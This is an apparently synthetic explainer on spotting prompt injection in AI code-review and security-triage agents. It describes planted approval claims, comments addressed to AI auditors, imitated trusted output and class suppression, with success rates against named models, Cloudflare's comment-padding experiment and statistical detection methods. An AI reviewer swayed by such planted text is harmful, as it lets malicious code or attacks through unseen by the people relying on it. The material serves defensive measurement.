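# Detecting Systematic Changes in the Verdicts of AI Review and Triage Agents After Prompt Injection

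## What review and triage agents decide, and how injected text changes it

A review agent is an AI system that reads a submission, such as a code change or a scientific paper, and approves it, rejects it or comments on it. A triage agent sorts incoming items, such as security alerts or bug reports, and decides which need attention. Both run on large language models, and both record a decision, called a verdict, on each item. The organisation that runs the agent often doesn't know the people who write the items, and some of them are attackers.

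Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction or as authority. Much of the concern about it is that agents will leak secrets or run commands, but an attacker targeting a review or triage agent only needs to change its verdict. One changed verdict may let one piece of bad code through, while many verdicts changed in the same direction amount to a new standard of judgement. That shift can show up in the approval rate, the share of bad items the agent catches, or the mix of problems it reports. These measures are hard to interpret because a language model also gives different verdicts on the same item from one run to the next without an attacker. The share of verdicts that change this way is called the background flip rate.

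### What follows from a verdict

On GitHub, the code-hosting service, a proposed change to a shared codebase is called a pull request, and a repository's rules can require one or more approvals before anyone merges it. By default, GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot code review, leaves a "Comment" review, which does not count toward required approvals, according to GitHub's documentation. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) reports that since 1 September 2026, administrators can let Copilot submit approvals that do count. The feature is in public preview. Administrators can restrict it to chosen file paths, and a new commit cancels any approval Copilot has already given.

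Every Copilot review now also carries an "approval assessment", which states whether Copilot considers the change ready. The assessment doesn't count under the merge rules, so a team can collect a series of verdicts from a repository where the agent has no authority. The attribution fields announced in GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) let a program pick out Copilot's reviews and comments.

Software could approve pull requests before AI review agents existed. GitHub (2022) introduced a setting to stop GitHub Actions, its automation service, from approving pull requests, but still counted such approvals by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. Now an approval can be based on a language model's reading of the submission.

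Anthropic has a similar product in public beta. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* lists the ways a change can merge when only its author has looked at it. Claude's approval can satisfy a GitHub rule that requires one approval. If the team's policy requires no human reviewers, a change written by a bot can merge without anyone seeing it. A rule that lets Claude approve changes does not itself start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that has had no review. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that Anthropic advises most customers to begin in observe-only mode, where the check displays what the policy would decide without enforcing it. By contrast, the AI findings described in GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026) are advisory and cannot block a merge.

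After a triage agent gives its verdict, often nothing further happens. Microsoft documents an agent in its Defender security product that starts automatically when a supported alert appears. The agent resolves alerts that it classifies as false positives, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the alert malicious. An analyst can therefore correct the agent when it wrongly keeps a harmless alert open, but when it wrongly resolves a real attack, the alert leaves the queue and nobody is required to read the agent's explanation.

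AI agents also triage bug reports. HackenProof, a platform that pays researchers for finding flaws, says AI triages 70% of submissions with no human involved, and that it received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026 (Ng, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). If that share held throughout the quarter, AI alone decided about 4,300 reports a month. HackerOne, a larger platform, has begun using agents to close clear-cut spam and duplicates. At the software company Elastic, a person makes the final decision on every report its own agent triages, but that agent receives only the reports that HackerOne's AI has passed on (*Agents vs. agents*). GitLab, a code-hosting company, lets teams run its false-positive detection over an entire backlog of scanner findings, so a skewed judgement could quickly affect years of accumulated findings.

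### Why planted text can act as an instruction

Databases once had a version of this problem and solved it by letting programmers send the query and the user's input separately. The database parses the query first, then treats the input as a value, whatever it contains. A language model instead receives the operator's instructions, the code, the author's description and the comments as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words), and it computes each next token from the whole sequence. Markers show where the operator's text ends, and training teaches the model to give that text more weight, but nothing in the computation guarantees that it will.

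Operators can't simply discard the untrusted text, because the agents need it to do their jobs. A review agent needs the author's description to judge whether the code does what the author intended, and a triage agent needs the log entry as evidence. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, lists issue texts, pull request descriptions, review comments, error traces and dependency changelogs among the things that can steer an agent once it reads them.

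*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested how much it helps to tell a model which text is data. The tests used gpt-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, on synthetic security logs with 120 malicious entries in each condition. With a bare prompt, false claims of authority inside the log fields led the model to label 68% of the malicious entries benign. Wrapping each field in tags and telling the model that field values were untrusted data reduced this to 15%. Text that imitated the structure of trusted output succeeded 17% of the time with or without the tags. Blunt commands to disregard earlier instructions never worked on this labelling task. These results come from one model at one time, and a 2026 model may do much better. The uneven effect of the tags is what one would expect if the model separates data from instructions only by habit, which some kinds of text disrupt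 and others do not.

Injected text need not look like a command. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) took code changes that reintroduce known vulnerabilities and submitted each one with several different descriptions, some of which claimed that colleagues had already approved the change. A review agent built on the model GLM-5 approved some changes under that claim, but it rejected over 80% of them when the same code came with other descriptions. The agent had treated a stranger's claim as authority, which is the sense of prompt injection that matters for verdicts. The 80% probably overstates the effect somewhat, because the researchers ran each agent once per pull request and then picked out the approvals, so some of the reversals may be ordinary variation between runs.

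Adding more reviewers does not create the missing boundary. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes review tiers in which either four AI reviewers vote or eight reviewers across three models pass their findings to another reviewer that checks and combines them. Voting removes mistakes that reviewers make independently, but they all read the same change, so text planted in it can push them all the same way. Mixing models should help somewhat, since in tests by Melo and colleagues, emotional appeals cut Grok Code Fast's rejection rate to 10% while DeepSeek V4-Flash still rejected 80%. GitHub's experiments on the Lite and Balanced tiers covered 1.4 million pull requests, but the results Help Net Security reports are about how many real issues the reviewers found, not about injection.

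### How far one injection reaches

Suppose an agent judges 1,000 code changes a month and approves 730 of them. Suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 are truly bad and that the agent flags 90 of those. (Real repositories have far fewer bad changes; the round number keeps the arithmetic short.)

An attacker who plants text in a single change can raise the monthly count of approvals from 730 to 731. If the changes arrive independently, chance alone makes that count vary with a standard deviation of about 14, so one extra approval can't be detected in any aggregate, however serious its consequences. To find it, the defender has to examine the change itself, for instance with a paired re-run, in which the agent judges the change with and without the suspect text and the defender compares the verdicts.

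If the same text appears in 60 of the bad changes and works every time, the agent approves about 54 that it would otherwise have caught. The month then ends with 784 approvals, nearly four standard deviations above normal, and a simple chart would show the increase. With ten such changes, approvals rise by only nine and the chart shows nothing unusual. Only items that the agent would otherwise have flagged can add to the count, so text that spreads through harmless submissions affects the approval rate less than the number of copies suggests.

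A persistent injection sits in the agent's memory or an instruction file, so it affects items whose authors had nothing to do with the attack. It could alter the verdicts on up to all 270 changes that the agent would have flagged that month, and the effect lasts until someone removes the text.

### Four ways for the output to go wrong

An injection's reach determines how many verdicts it can alter, and the altered verdicts can take several forms. In blanket approval, the agent approves nearly everything, regardless of its content. Counting approvals will reveal this if the injection reaches enough items. In class suppression, the agent stops reporting one kind of vulnerability, such as SQL injection (a flaw that lets user input run as a database command), and otherwise behaves as before. Its reviews still contain sensible findings and its approval rate hardly changes, so a person who samples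 a few reviews will probably find nothing wrong.

A softened summary leaves even less evidence in the record. When Pandey and Bhujang asked their model for incident summaries instead of labels, text that imitated trusted structure succeeded in 96% of cases under the bare prompt. Success meant that the summary omitted the attack, downplayed it or concluded that no action was necessary. They counted no explicit benign labels in those outputs, but that count may be too low, because the one sample output they print describes the entry as benign and their method seems to miss such wording. Even so, a monitor that counts labels would have little to count when the change is in what the summary omits.

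Injected text can also make the agent return no verdict, a malformed one, or an incomplete review. The attacker gains a delay if the surrounding software holds the item for a person, or an approval if it treats an empty result as "no findings". Reviews also fail for innocent reasons, and GitHub notes that Copilot now retries a failed or timed-out review once. To see a pattern, a defender therefore has to log failures as a separate category and keep the failed first attempts.

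### Two kinds of error

An agent's judgment of an item has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the item is bad and whether the agent flags it. For the agent with 1,000 changes a month, the outcomes are as follows.

| True state | Agent flags | Agent approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 (caught) | 10 (missed) | 100 |
| Harmless | 180 (false alarms) | 720 (correctly passed) | 900 |
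| All | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, H, is the share of bad items that the agent flags, here 90 of 100, or 0.90. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 180 of 900, or 0.20. Each of these rates uses only one row of the table. The approval rate combines both rows, and because most items are harmless, it mainly reflects the agent's decisions on those.

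Published results often include one of the two rates and a figure that resembles the other. GitHub estimated that Copilot's Balanced tier caught 61% of issues in its tests and that 75% of its comments pointed to real issues, according to Help Net Security. The 61% is a detection rate, though for issues rather than whole changes. The 75% is the share of comments that were right, and converting it to a false-alarm rate requires knowing how much harmless code Copilot passed without comment. The benchmark by Melo and colleagues contains only vulnerable changes, so it measures only detection, and an agent that rejected every pull request would get a perfect score.

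With both rates in hand, a defender can ask a more useful question than whether the agent has become worse: did it become more reluctant to flag, or did it become less able to tell bad from harmless? Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick faint signals out of noise, separates the two. It supposes that each item gives the agent some amount of evidence of a problem. The amounts for harmless items form one bell curve and the amounts for bad items form another, further to the right and equally wide. The agent flags an item when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Two numbers then describe its behaviour:

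d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.20) is −0.84. The quantity d' (read "d prime") measures discrimination, which is how well the agent separates bad items from harmless ones regardless of its threshold. It is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The quantity c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive when the agent is reluctant to flag items and negative when it flags them readily.

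The agent in the table has d' = 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 and c = −(1.28 − 0.84)/2 = −0.22, so it separates the two groups fairly well and leans slightly toward flagging.

If injected text raises c by 1 and leaves d' unchanged, rearranging the formulas gives z(H) = d'/2 − c = 1.06 − 0.78 = 0.28, so H is about 0.61, and z(F) = −d'/2 − c = −1.06 − 0.78 = −1.84, so F is about 0.03. This is a threshold shift, in which both rates fall because the agent needs more evidence before it flags a change. It now misses 39 bad changes a month instead of 10, and raises about 30 false alarms instead of 180. Because the developers see far fewer pointless objections, they may well think that someone has improved the agent.

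The same 39 misses can also have a different cause. Suppose the injected text distracts the agent from the code, so that d' drops to 1.00 and c becomes 0.23. Then H is again 0.61, but F rises slightly to 0.23, and the agent approves 730 changes, the same number as before the attack.

| Case | H | F | d' | c | Approved of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.12 | −0.22 | 730 |
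| Threshold shift | 0.61 | 0.03 | 2.12 | 0.78 | 909 |
| Loss of discrimination | 0.61 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 730 |
| Working text in bad items only | 0.61 | 0.20 | 1.12 | 0.28 | 759 |
| Class suppression, all classes pooled | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.45 | 0.11 | 747 |

(The values of d' and c come from unrounded rates.)

The row for text that appears only in bad items shows how these numbers depend on which items the text reaches. An attacker who plants text only in his own malicious submissions cannot affect how the agent treats other people's harmless ones, so H falls and F stays the same. The formulas then give lower discrimination and a higher threshold, although the agent handles clean items as it did before. For a pure threshold shift, in which F also falls, the text must reach harmless items too, and a persistent injection is the obvious way to get it there. An unexplained drop in false alarms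 is therefore worth investigating, even if it is welcome.

Class suppression fits this scheme badly. Suppose that 20 of the 100 bad changes contain SQL injection, that the agent goes from flagging 18 of them to flagging one, and that F stays at 0.20. The detection rate for SQL injection falls from 0.90 to 0.05, while the rate for the other 80 bad changes stays at 0.90. Pooled over all classes, H becomes 0.73 and d' becomes 1.45. The agent approves 17 more changes a month, which is little more than one standard deviation of ordinary variation. The pooled d' makes the agent look moderately worse at detecting every class. Calculating H separately for each class shows that the agent has almost stopped detecting SQL injection and still detects the others as well as before.

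Those separate rates should each be compared with their own history, because they differ a good deal between classes even without suppression. The agents that Melo and colleagues tested caught SQL injection most reliably and had the most trouble with use-after-free errors, in which a program goes on using memory it has already released. Review agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gave an explicit security reason for rejecting the change in more than 80% of the SQL injection cases, but in only 30% and 20% of the use-after-free cases, respectively, so a low rate of use-after-free reports may be normal for an agent.

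The formulas fail when the agent approves everything, because H and F are both zero and z(0) is minus infinity. Analysts usually avoid this by adding half an item to each cell of the table, but d' then depends almost entirely on the correction, and they cannot tell whether the agent has lost its ability to distinguish good items from bad or has only stopped acting on it.

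## How much verdicts vary without an attack

A change in an agent's verdicts is evidence of injected text only if it is larger than the changes that happen without an attack, or different in kind. Some of this ordinary variation comes from the agent itself, and the rest comes from changes in its surroundings, such as a new model version, an edited prompt or a different mix of submissions.

### Repeated runs of the same input

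To generate each token, a language model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software that runs the model usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and at 0, it always picks the most probable token. When a review agent writes a few paragraphs of reasoning before giving its verdict, the software makes hundreds of draws, and an early one can lead the reasoning to a different conclusion.

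Most measurements of this variation come from research on LLM judges, which are language models that grade or compare other models' answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two older OpenAI models to pick the better answer in each of 29 pairs, 50 times per pair. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict on their pair. This rate varied widely between pairs. It was zero on about a third of them and 56% on one, with a median of 4% for one model and 6% for the other. Both answers in each pair were good, which made the task hard. The order of the answers also varied between trials, so some of the variation may be due to order rather than random sampling.

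Yagubyan's figure measures how often a judge gives the less common verdict on an item, which is not quite the same as a background flip rate, or how often two runs disagree. If an agent approves an item with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so when an item gets the less common verdict in 10% of runs, two runs disagree on it 18% of the time. Yagubyan's average corresponds to a background flip rate between 14% and 24%, depending on how unevenly the judges' inconsistency was spread. Researchers use "flip rate" for both quantities, so a defender who uses a published figure should check which one it is.

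Security reviews also vary from run to run. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) used five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models to scan ten small JavaScript projects five times each. The researchers work for Snyk, which sells a code scanner, and they used that scanner's findings as the reference list. Of the 158 findings that matched the list, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 extra findings that were not on the list, 80 appeared in only one run. The scoring exaggerates this contrast, because a finding matched the list if it had the right type of vulnerability, but an extra finding counted as a repeat only if it had the same type, file and line. The models still differed a lot under the same scoring. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced five extra findings, all of which appeared in at least two runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced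 60, of which 37 appeared in only one.

As in the tests by Melo and colleagues, the results depended on the vulnerability class. All five configurations found the listed SQL injection flaws in every run. For missing resource limits, which let a user exhaust a server's memory or processing time, the average share they found ranged from 8% to 48%. A halt in resource-limit reports might therefore be harder to notice than a halt in SQL injection reports, which would stand out at once.

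How much verdicts vary depends on the task and the prompt as well as the model. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) studies a related task, in which a model decides whether a software test is flaky (sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code), and reports that repeated classifications differed on 0% to 25% of items. In a simulation of alert triage, about 10% of verdicts flipped.

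### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

Verdicts change even at temperature 0, where there is no random sampling. Yagubyan's two judges still differed from their most common verdict 2.8% and 7.9% of the time at that setting.

The same input can get different verdicts because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the sum of a list of numbers depends on the order of addition. For example, a program that computes (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gets 0, but one that computes 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software changes the order of addition with the batch size. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers on a busy server than on a quiet one. The most probable token usually stays the same, but when two tokens are nearly tied, their ranking can reverse, and everything the model writes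 afterwards may differ.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traced the variation to batch size. The company sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

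This remedy slows the server. In a separate speed test by Thinking Machines Lab, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar mode in SGLang, an open-source serving engine. Only the server's operator can turn on such a mode, so a team that uses a model through an API depends on the provider. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the type and number of graphics processors also affect the output, most of all in models that reason at length, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

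*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how often AI judges change their verdicts when given the same item repeatedly. Four judges on Google's cloud platform compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer, ten times per item, at temperature 0 and with the model version unchanged. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge in the study, changed 4.9%. All of Gemini's changes came from roughly one item in eight, and on those items it changed about 40% of its verdicts.

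Gemini's totals were much steadier than its individual verdicts, and the set of models at the top of its rankings was the same in all ten runs. For the noisier Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs. Totals are steadier because flips in opposite directions cancel, and when only chance differs between two runs, a flip from "flag" to "approve" is as likely as the reverse. If 100 of 1,000 verdicts change, the approval count typically moves by about 10.

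### When the model behind the API changes

Providers update their models, sometimes without changing their names. Ayyagari cites work from 2023 in which Lingjiao Chen and colleagues showed that ChatGPT's behaviour had shifted substantially over a few months. Even a careful operator can't always keep using the same model. During Ayyagari's own study, an older Gemini model intended for comparison disappeared from Google's platform.

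*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats detecting such a change as the standard statistical question of whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution. The tester sends fixed prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the API, collects several answers to each prompt from both, and calculates how different the two sets are. To find out how much difference chance alone would produce, the tester can pool the answers to each prompt, split them at random many times, and recalculate the difference each time. If the real difference exceeds nearly all of the random ones, the API is probably serving something else. This method accounts for ordinary variation because it compares sets of answers rather than single ones.

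*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to resellers of access to commercial models, alongside a fingerprinting method that identifies a model by its characteristic answers. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" gave measurably different outputs from the official versions on a mathematics benchmark and a science benchmark. A pass would not have proved that the reseller was honest, because the test covers only the prompts the tester tries.

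The operator of a review agent usually has no trusted copy of a closed model, so they have to compare its current answers with answers saved earlier from the same API. The test prompts should include code reviews, because an update could make the model more lenient toward insecure code without changing its answers about mathematics. The prompts should go straight to the API, without the agent's memory or instruction files. If the current answers differ from the saved ones, the model or the way the provider runs it has probably changed. If they match but the agent's own verdicts have shifted, the cause is more likely to be in the agent's prompt, its memory or the incoming items, and a persistent injection becomes a serious possibility.

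### Edits to the prompt and changes in what arrives

Operators also change verdicts when they rewrite their own instructions. When Yagubyan reworded the judges' prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict over 20 runs changed in 5 of 20 cases.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) separated the effect of rewording from run-to-run variation. Its AI judges read a written safety policy and a record of an agent's actions, then decided whether the agent had behaved safely. The researchers rewrote the policy in ways that three annotators certified as equivalent, counted the changed verdicts, and subtracted the share that changed when they reran the original prompt. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that share. In three of the four small models, the rewrite that changed the most verdicts only moved the policy's exceptions to a section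 at the front. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess, so this weakness may be shrinking.

The same researchers then replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe". An operator who softens a few phrases in a review agent's instructions could cause a threshold shift as one-sided as an attacker's. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) similarly lists as a limitation that minor changes in wording or layout can alter how often a model misses faulty code or rejects sound code.

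The approval rate can rise or fall even if the agent judges exactly as before. Suppose the agent that catches 90% of bad changes and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones sees the number of bad changes fall from 100 in 1,000 to 50. It now approves 5 bad changes and 760 harmless ones, a total of 765, up from 730. That is 2.5 standard deviations above normal on the simple calculation, even though only the code has improved. The detection rate also depends on the mix of flaws. An agent that catches every flaw of one class and half of another will catch 90% overall when the first class makes up four in five flaws, and 80% when it makes up three in five.

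With 730 approvals expected among 1,000 independent changes, the variance of the monthly count is about 197, which gives the standard deviation of 14. Some of this variance comes from the agent's inconsistency between runs. An item that the agent approves with probability p contributes p(1 − p), which is half the chance that two runs disagree on it. With a background flip rate of 10%, these contributions add up to 1,000 × 0.05 = 50. The other 147, about three quarters of the total, comes from which changes happened to arrive. If a defender has the agent judge the same 1,000 old changes each month, this second source of variance disappears and the standard deviation falls to about 7.

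### Placebo edits

The background flip rate is too low a baseline for a paired re-run, because removing the suspect text changes the input. The model computes different internal values from the shorter item, so a borderline verdict may flip even if the removed text was irrelevant. On a server with no run-to-run variation, the background flip rate would be zero, and every flip in the paired re-run would look like the effect of an injection.

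Harmless edits can change verdicts. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then changed the claims' tone, word order, length or formatting while keeping the meaning. About 5.5% of the verdicts changed. That figure depends partly on the researchers' method, because they converted the judges' scores into verdicts using cut-offs that kept at least 90% of the verdicts unchanged. Vulnerability detectors have a similar weakness. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which detectors performed worse on code with renamed variables or changed formatting.

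A defender can measure this sensitivity with a placebo edit, by replacing the suspect text in the item with harmless text and counting how often the verdict changes. Researchers have built similar controls for other purposes. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) compared edits that introduce a flaw into a paper with edits that do not affect its soundness. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) studied whether comments help models write code, and its controls were random text of the same length as the real comments and comments written for a different problem. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) tested whether a model would give up a correct answer after reading an assertion that a different answer was correct, and its placebo asserted an option that did not exist.

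For a review agent, a good placebo would be an ordinary developer comment about another function. It should match the suspect text in position and length and make no claim about safety or approval. Random characters are a worse choice because they might disrupt the agent more than normal prose does and set the baseline too high. Using several placebos also makes sense, since any one comment may have an unusual effect.

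Suppose the agent judges 200 changes with the suspect text removed, and then judges them again in three versions. The numbers here are invented.

| Second version | Flag to approve | Approve to flag | Verdicts changed | Net gain in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the first | 6 | 6 | 12 (6%) | 0 |
| With a placebo edit | 12 | 8 | 20 (10%) | 4 |
| With the suspect text | 31 | 5 | 36 (18%) | 26 |

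The suspect text seems to account for 24 extra verdict changes when compared with identical runs, but it accounts for only 16 when compared with the placebo. Using identical runs as the baseline therefore overstates the effect by half. The net gain in approvals is stronger evidence of an effect, at 26 with the suspect text and 4 with the placebo.

The placebo row is lopsided on purpose. Between two identical runs, verdicts must flip equally often in each direction on average, but between an unedited item and an edited one they need not. *LLMxCPG* (2025) describes a vulnerability detector that became more likely to flag code in one dataset after edits that left the program's behaviour unchanged. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tests for the same kind of asymmetry in judges that decide whether a text is biased, using noise that leaves the text's meaning intact. A defender who finds that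 removing a comment makes the agent stricter should therefore check whether removing any comment has the same effect.

The way a defender chooses items can also create a false effect. Someone who suspects an attack will pick out surprising approvals and run them again without the suspect text. Some of those approvals were chance results on borderline items, and the agent will flag them on a second run whether or not the text is there. The defender can avoid this by ignoring the original verdict and running each item several times with the text and several times without it. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of 50 runs 87% of the time, and it took 11 runs for a majority vote to reach 95%. On the pairs where the judges' verdicts varied most, even 50 runs could be too few to reach 95%.

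### Items that arrive in clusters

The standard deviation of 14 applies only if the 1,000 changes are independent, and real changes seldom are. One developer may submit ten changes in the same style, or a repository may have old code that the agent always objects to. If the agent approves one of those changes, it is more likely to approve the others.

Suppose each verdict has variance v, changes arrive in clusters of m, and any two verdicts in a cluster have correlation r. The variance of the number of approvals in one cluster is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

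mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv[1 + (m − 1)r]

If the m verdicts in a cluster were independent, the variance of their total would be mv, where v is the variance of a single verdict. A correlation of r between verdicts in the same cluster multiplies that variance by 1 + (m − 1)r. With clusters of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The standard deviation of the monthly count then rises from 14 to about 19, and the 1,000 changes carry about as much information as 526 independent ones.

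Even a correlation of 0.1 greatly increases false alarms if the defender ignores it. Limits set two standard deviations either side of the average should raise an alarm in about 5% of months without an attack, but ignoring the clusters increases that to about 15%. Control charts, which plot a count over time against its normal range, usually have limits at three standard deviations, where ignoring the clusters increases false alarms from about 0.3% of months to 3%. The 784 approvals that looked nearly four standard deviations above normal are only 2.8 above it when the standard deviation accounts for clustering.

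Large clusters increase the standard deviation the most. If clusters differ in size, m becomes the sum of the squared sizes divided by the total number of items. Suppose an automated account submits 200 of the 1,000 changes, and the rest come in clusters of 10. Then m is 48, the factor is 5.7, and the standard deviation is about 33. It would make sense to count that account separately.

The correlation is rarely known in advance, but a defender can estimate the whole factor by dividing the variance of past monthly counts by the variance expected under independence, provided those months had no attacks or major changes. The defender can also resample whole clusters, drawing authors or repositories at random and keeping all of their submissions together. Weng and colleagues did the equivalent for repeated judgements, keeping all verdicts on an item together in each of 10,000 resamples. The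 same caution applies to placebo tests, because ten runs on each of 100 items are not 1,000 independent observations.

### What marks a systematic shift

Run-to-run variation has no preferred direction, which gives a simple test for a systematic shift. If the agent judges 1,000 saved changes again and 100 verdicts differ from last month's, about 50 should have moved toward approval, with a standard deviation of 5 if the verdicts flip independently. Sixty would be mildly suspicious, and 70 would be very hard to explain by chance. The total number of flips is less informative because an agent's verdicts can become less consistent without becoming more lenient.

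Chance flips occur mostly in borderline items, while an injection may affect one vulnerability class, one author's submissions or the items that contain a certain passage. Checking each group separately makes such a shift easier to see but produces more false alarms. A defender who checks 20 classes each month at the 5% level should expect about one to look abnormal by chance. Checking whether the shift persists helps, because a given class has only a 1 in 400 chance of crossing the limit by chance two months in a row if the months are independent, whereas a persistent injection will keep suppressing its class until someone removes it.

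Knowing when a shift in verdicts began can tie it to a cause. The defender should take candidate dates from a log of model versions, prompt edits, newly added repositories and changes to the agent's memory, because testing every day until one fits will turn up a convincing break even in random variation.

None of these signs is unique to an attack, because harmless changes can produce them too.

| Cause | Direction | Where the changes gather | How long it lasts | Start date |
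|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | None | Borderline items | Varies with each run | None |
| Model update | Often one-sided | Any class, or all | Until the next update | Date of the update |
| Prompt edit | Often one-sided | Whatever the edit affects | Until the next edit | In the operator's log |
| Different incoming items | Often one-sided | New sources or classes | While the mix lasts | May be gradual |
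| Text planted in submissions | Usually toward approval | Items that contain it | While such items arrive | First such item |
| Persistent injection | Usually toward approval | One class, or all | Until someone removes it | Change to memory or instructions |

Having the agent judge a fixed set of old items again rules out a change in the mix of submissions, and sending saved prompts directly to the API tests for a model update. A prompt edit should be in the log, and the operator can restore the old wording to see whether the verdicts return to normal. Text planted in new submissions will not affect verdicts on the fixed set unless it has reached the agent's memory, so if a shift appears only in live items, the operator needs paired re-runs of those items, with placebos.

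## Cloudflare's test of AI auditors on malicious scripts

Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, lets customers run small programs called Workers on its servers, and it checks those programs for abuse. In March 2026, its threat intelligence team, Cloudforce One, was investigating a surge of scripts that relay VPN and proxy traffic when it found one with thousands of lines of comments addressed to AI reviewers. The comments, which have no effect on how the program runs, claimed in several languages that the code was legitimate.

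Cloudflare (2026) then measured how such comments affect detection. In a first round of 2,700 calls, the team gave models snippets of about 1,500 words with a block of comments at the top. The comments increased detection for most of the cheaper models. But an auditor in real use sees the whole script, and attackers sometimes scatter comments through it, so the team ran a larger experiment that included both conditions.

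### How the experiment worked

The team used 100 scripts that Cloudflare's blocking rules had caught and the company had confirmed as malicious or abusive. Of these, 52 were phishing pages, 35 relayed traffic, seven hosted files and six abused streaming. Some broke Cloudflare's rules without being malware in the usual sense, so a model that called a proxy script harmless may not have missed anything in the code.

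Each script had 23 variants, with up to 1,000 comments inserted at random points between statements. The comments were in English, Estonian, Arabic, Chinese or Russian. Seven models judged each variant as malicious or benign, and the team also recorded unusable answers. It labelled three of the models "frontier" and four cheaper, faster ones "non-frontier", but didn't name them. The models could read between 376KB and 2.8MB at once, and the team shortened 47 scripts to fit.

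Cloudflare reports 18,400 calls in total, but the published tables cover only seven models. Seven models judging 23 variants of each of 100 scripts would need 16,100 calls, and eight would need 18,400, so the team either left one model out of the tables or made some calls more than once.

Leaving the models unnamed is a bigger problem, because nobody can repeat the test or find out whether newer versions behave differently. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) lists ambiguous model versions among nine common pitfalls in security research on language models. Another is truncating inputs to fit the model's context window, which matters a good deal for Cloudflare's largest files. Cloudflare is not unusual in this respect, since the paper reports at least one of the pitfalls in all 72 papers checked.

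The experiment also had no harmless scripts as controls, so it measured detection rates but not false-alarm rates. It had no placebo edits, and Cloudflare reports no repeat runs to measure the background flip rate.

### What the comments did to each model

These are the detection rates for the original scripts and for the versions with 20 and 1,000 English comments.

| Model | No comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
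|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier model 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier model 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Non-frontier model 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Non-frontier model 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier model 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Non-frontier model 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

Non-frontier model 1 started with the highest detection rate, but its rate fell by 23 percentage points when the scripts contained 20 comments. With a background flip rate of 10%, chance would typically move a model's rate by about three points on 100 scripts, so most of the other models' changes at 20 comments are small enough to be noise. The ten-point rise for Non-frontier model 2 is harder to explain by chance.

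The 23-point fall is too large for chance even if the model's verdicts were very unstable. The model had missed only 10 scripts at first, so at most 10 verdicts could have changed from benign to malicious. Given the net loss of 23, at most 33 changed the other way, for a maximum of 43 changes. By chance, those 43 should have split about evenly, and a split of 33 to 10 is 3.5 standard deviations from even. With fewer changes, the split would be more lopsided.

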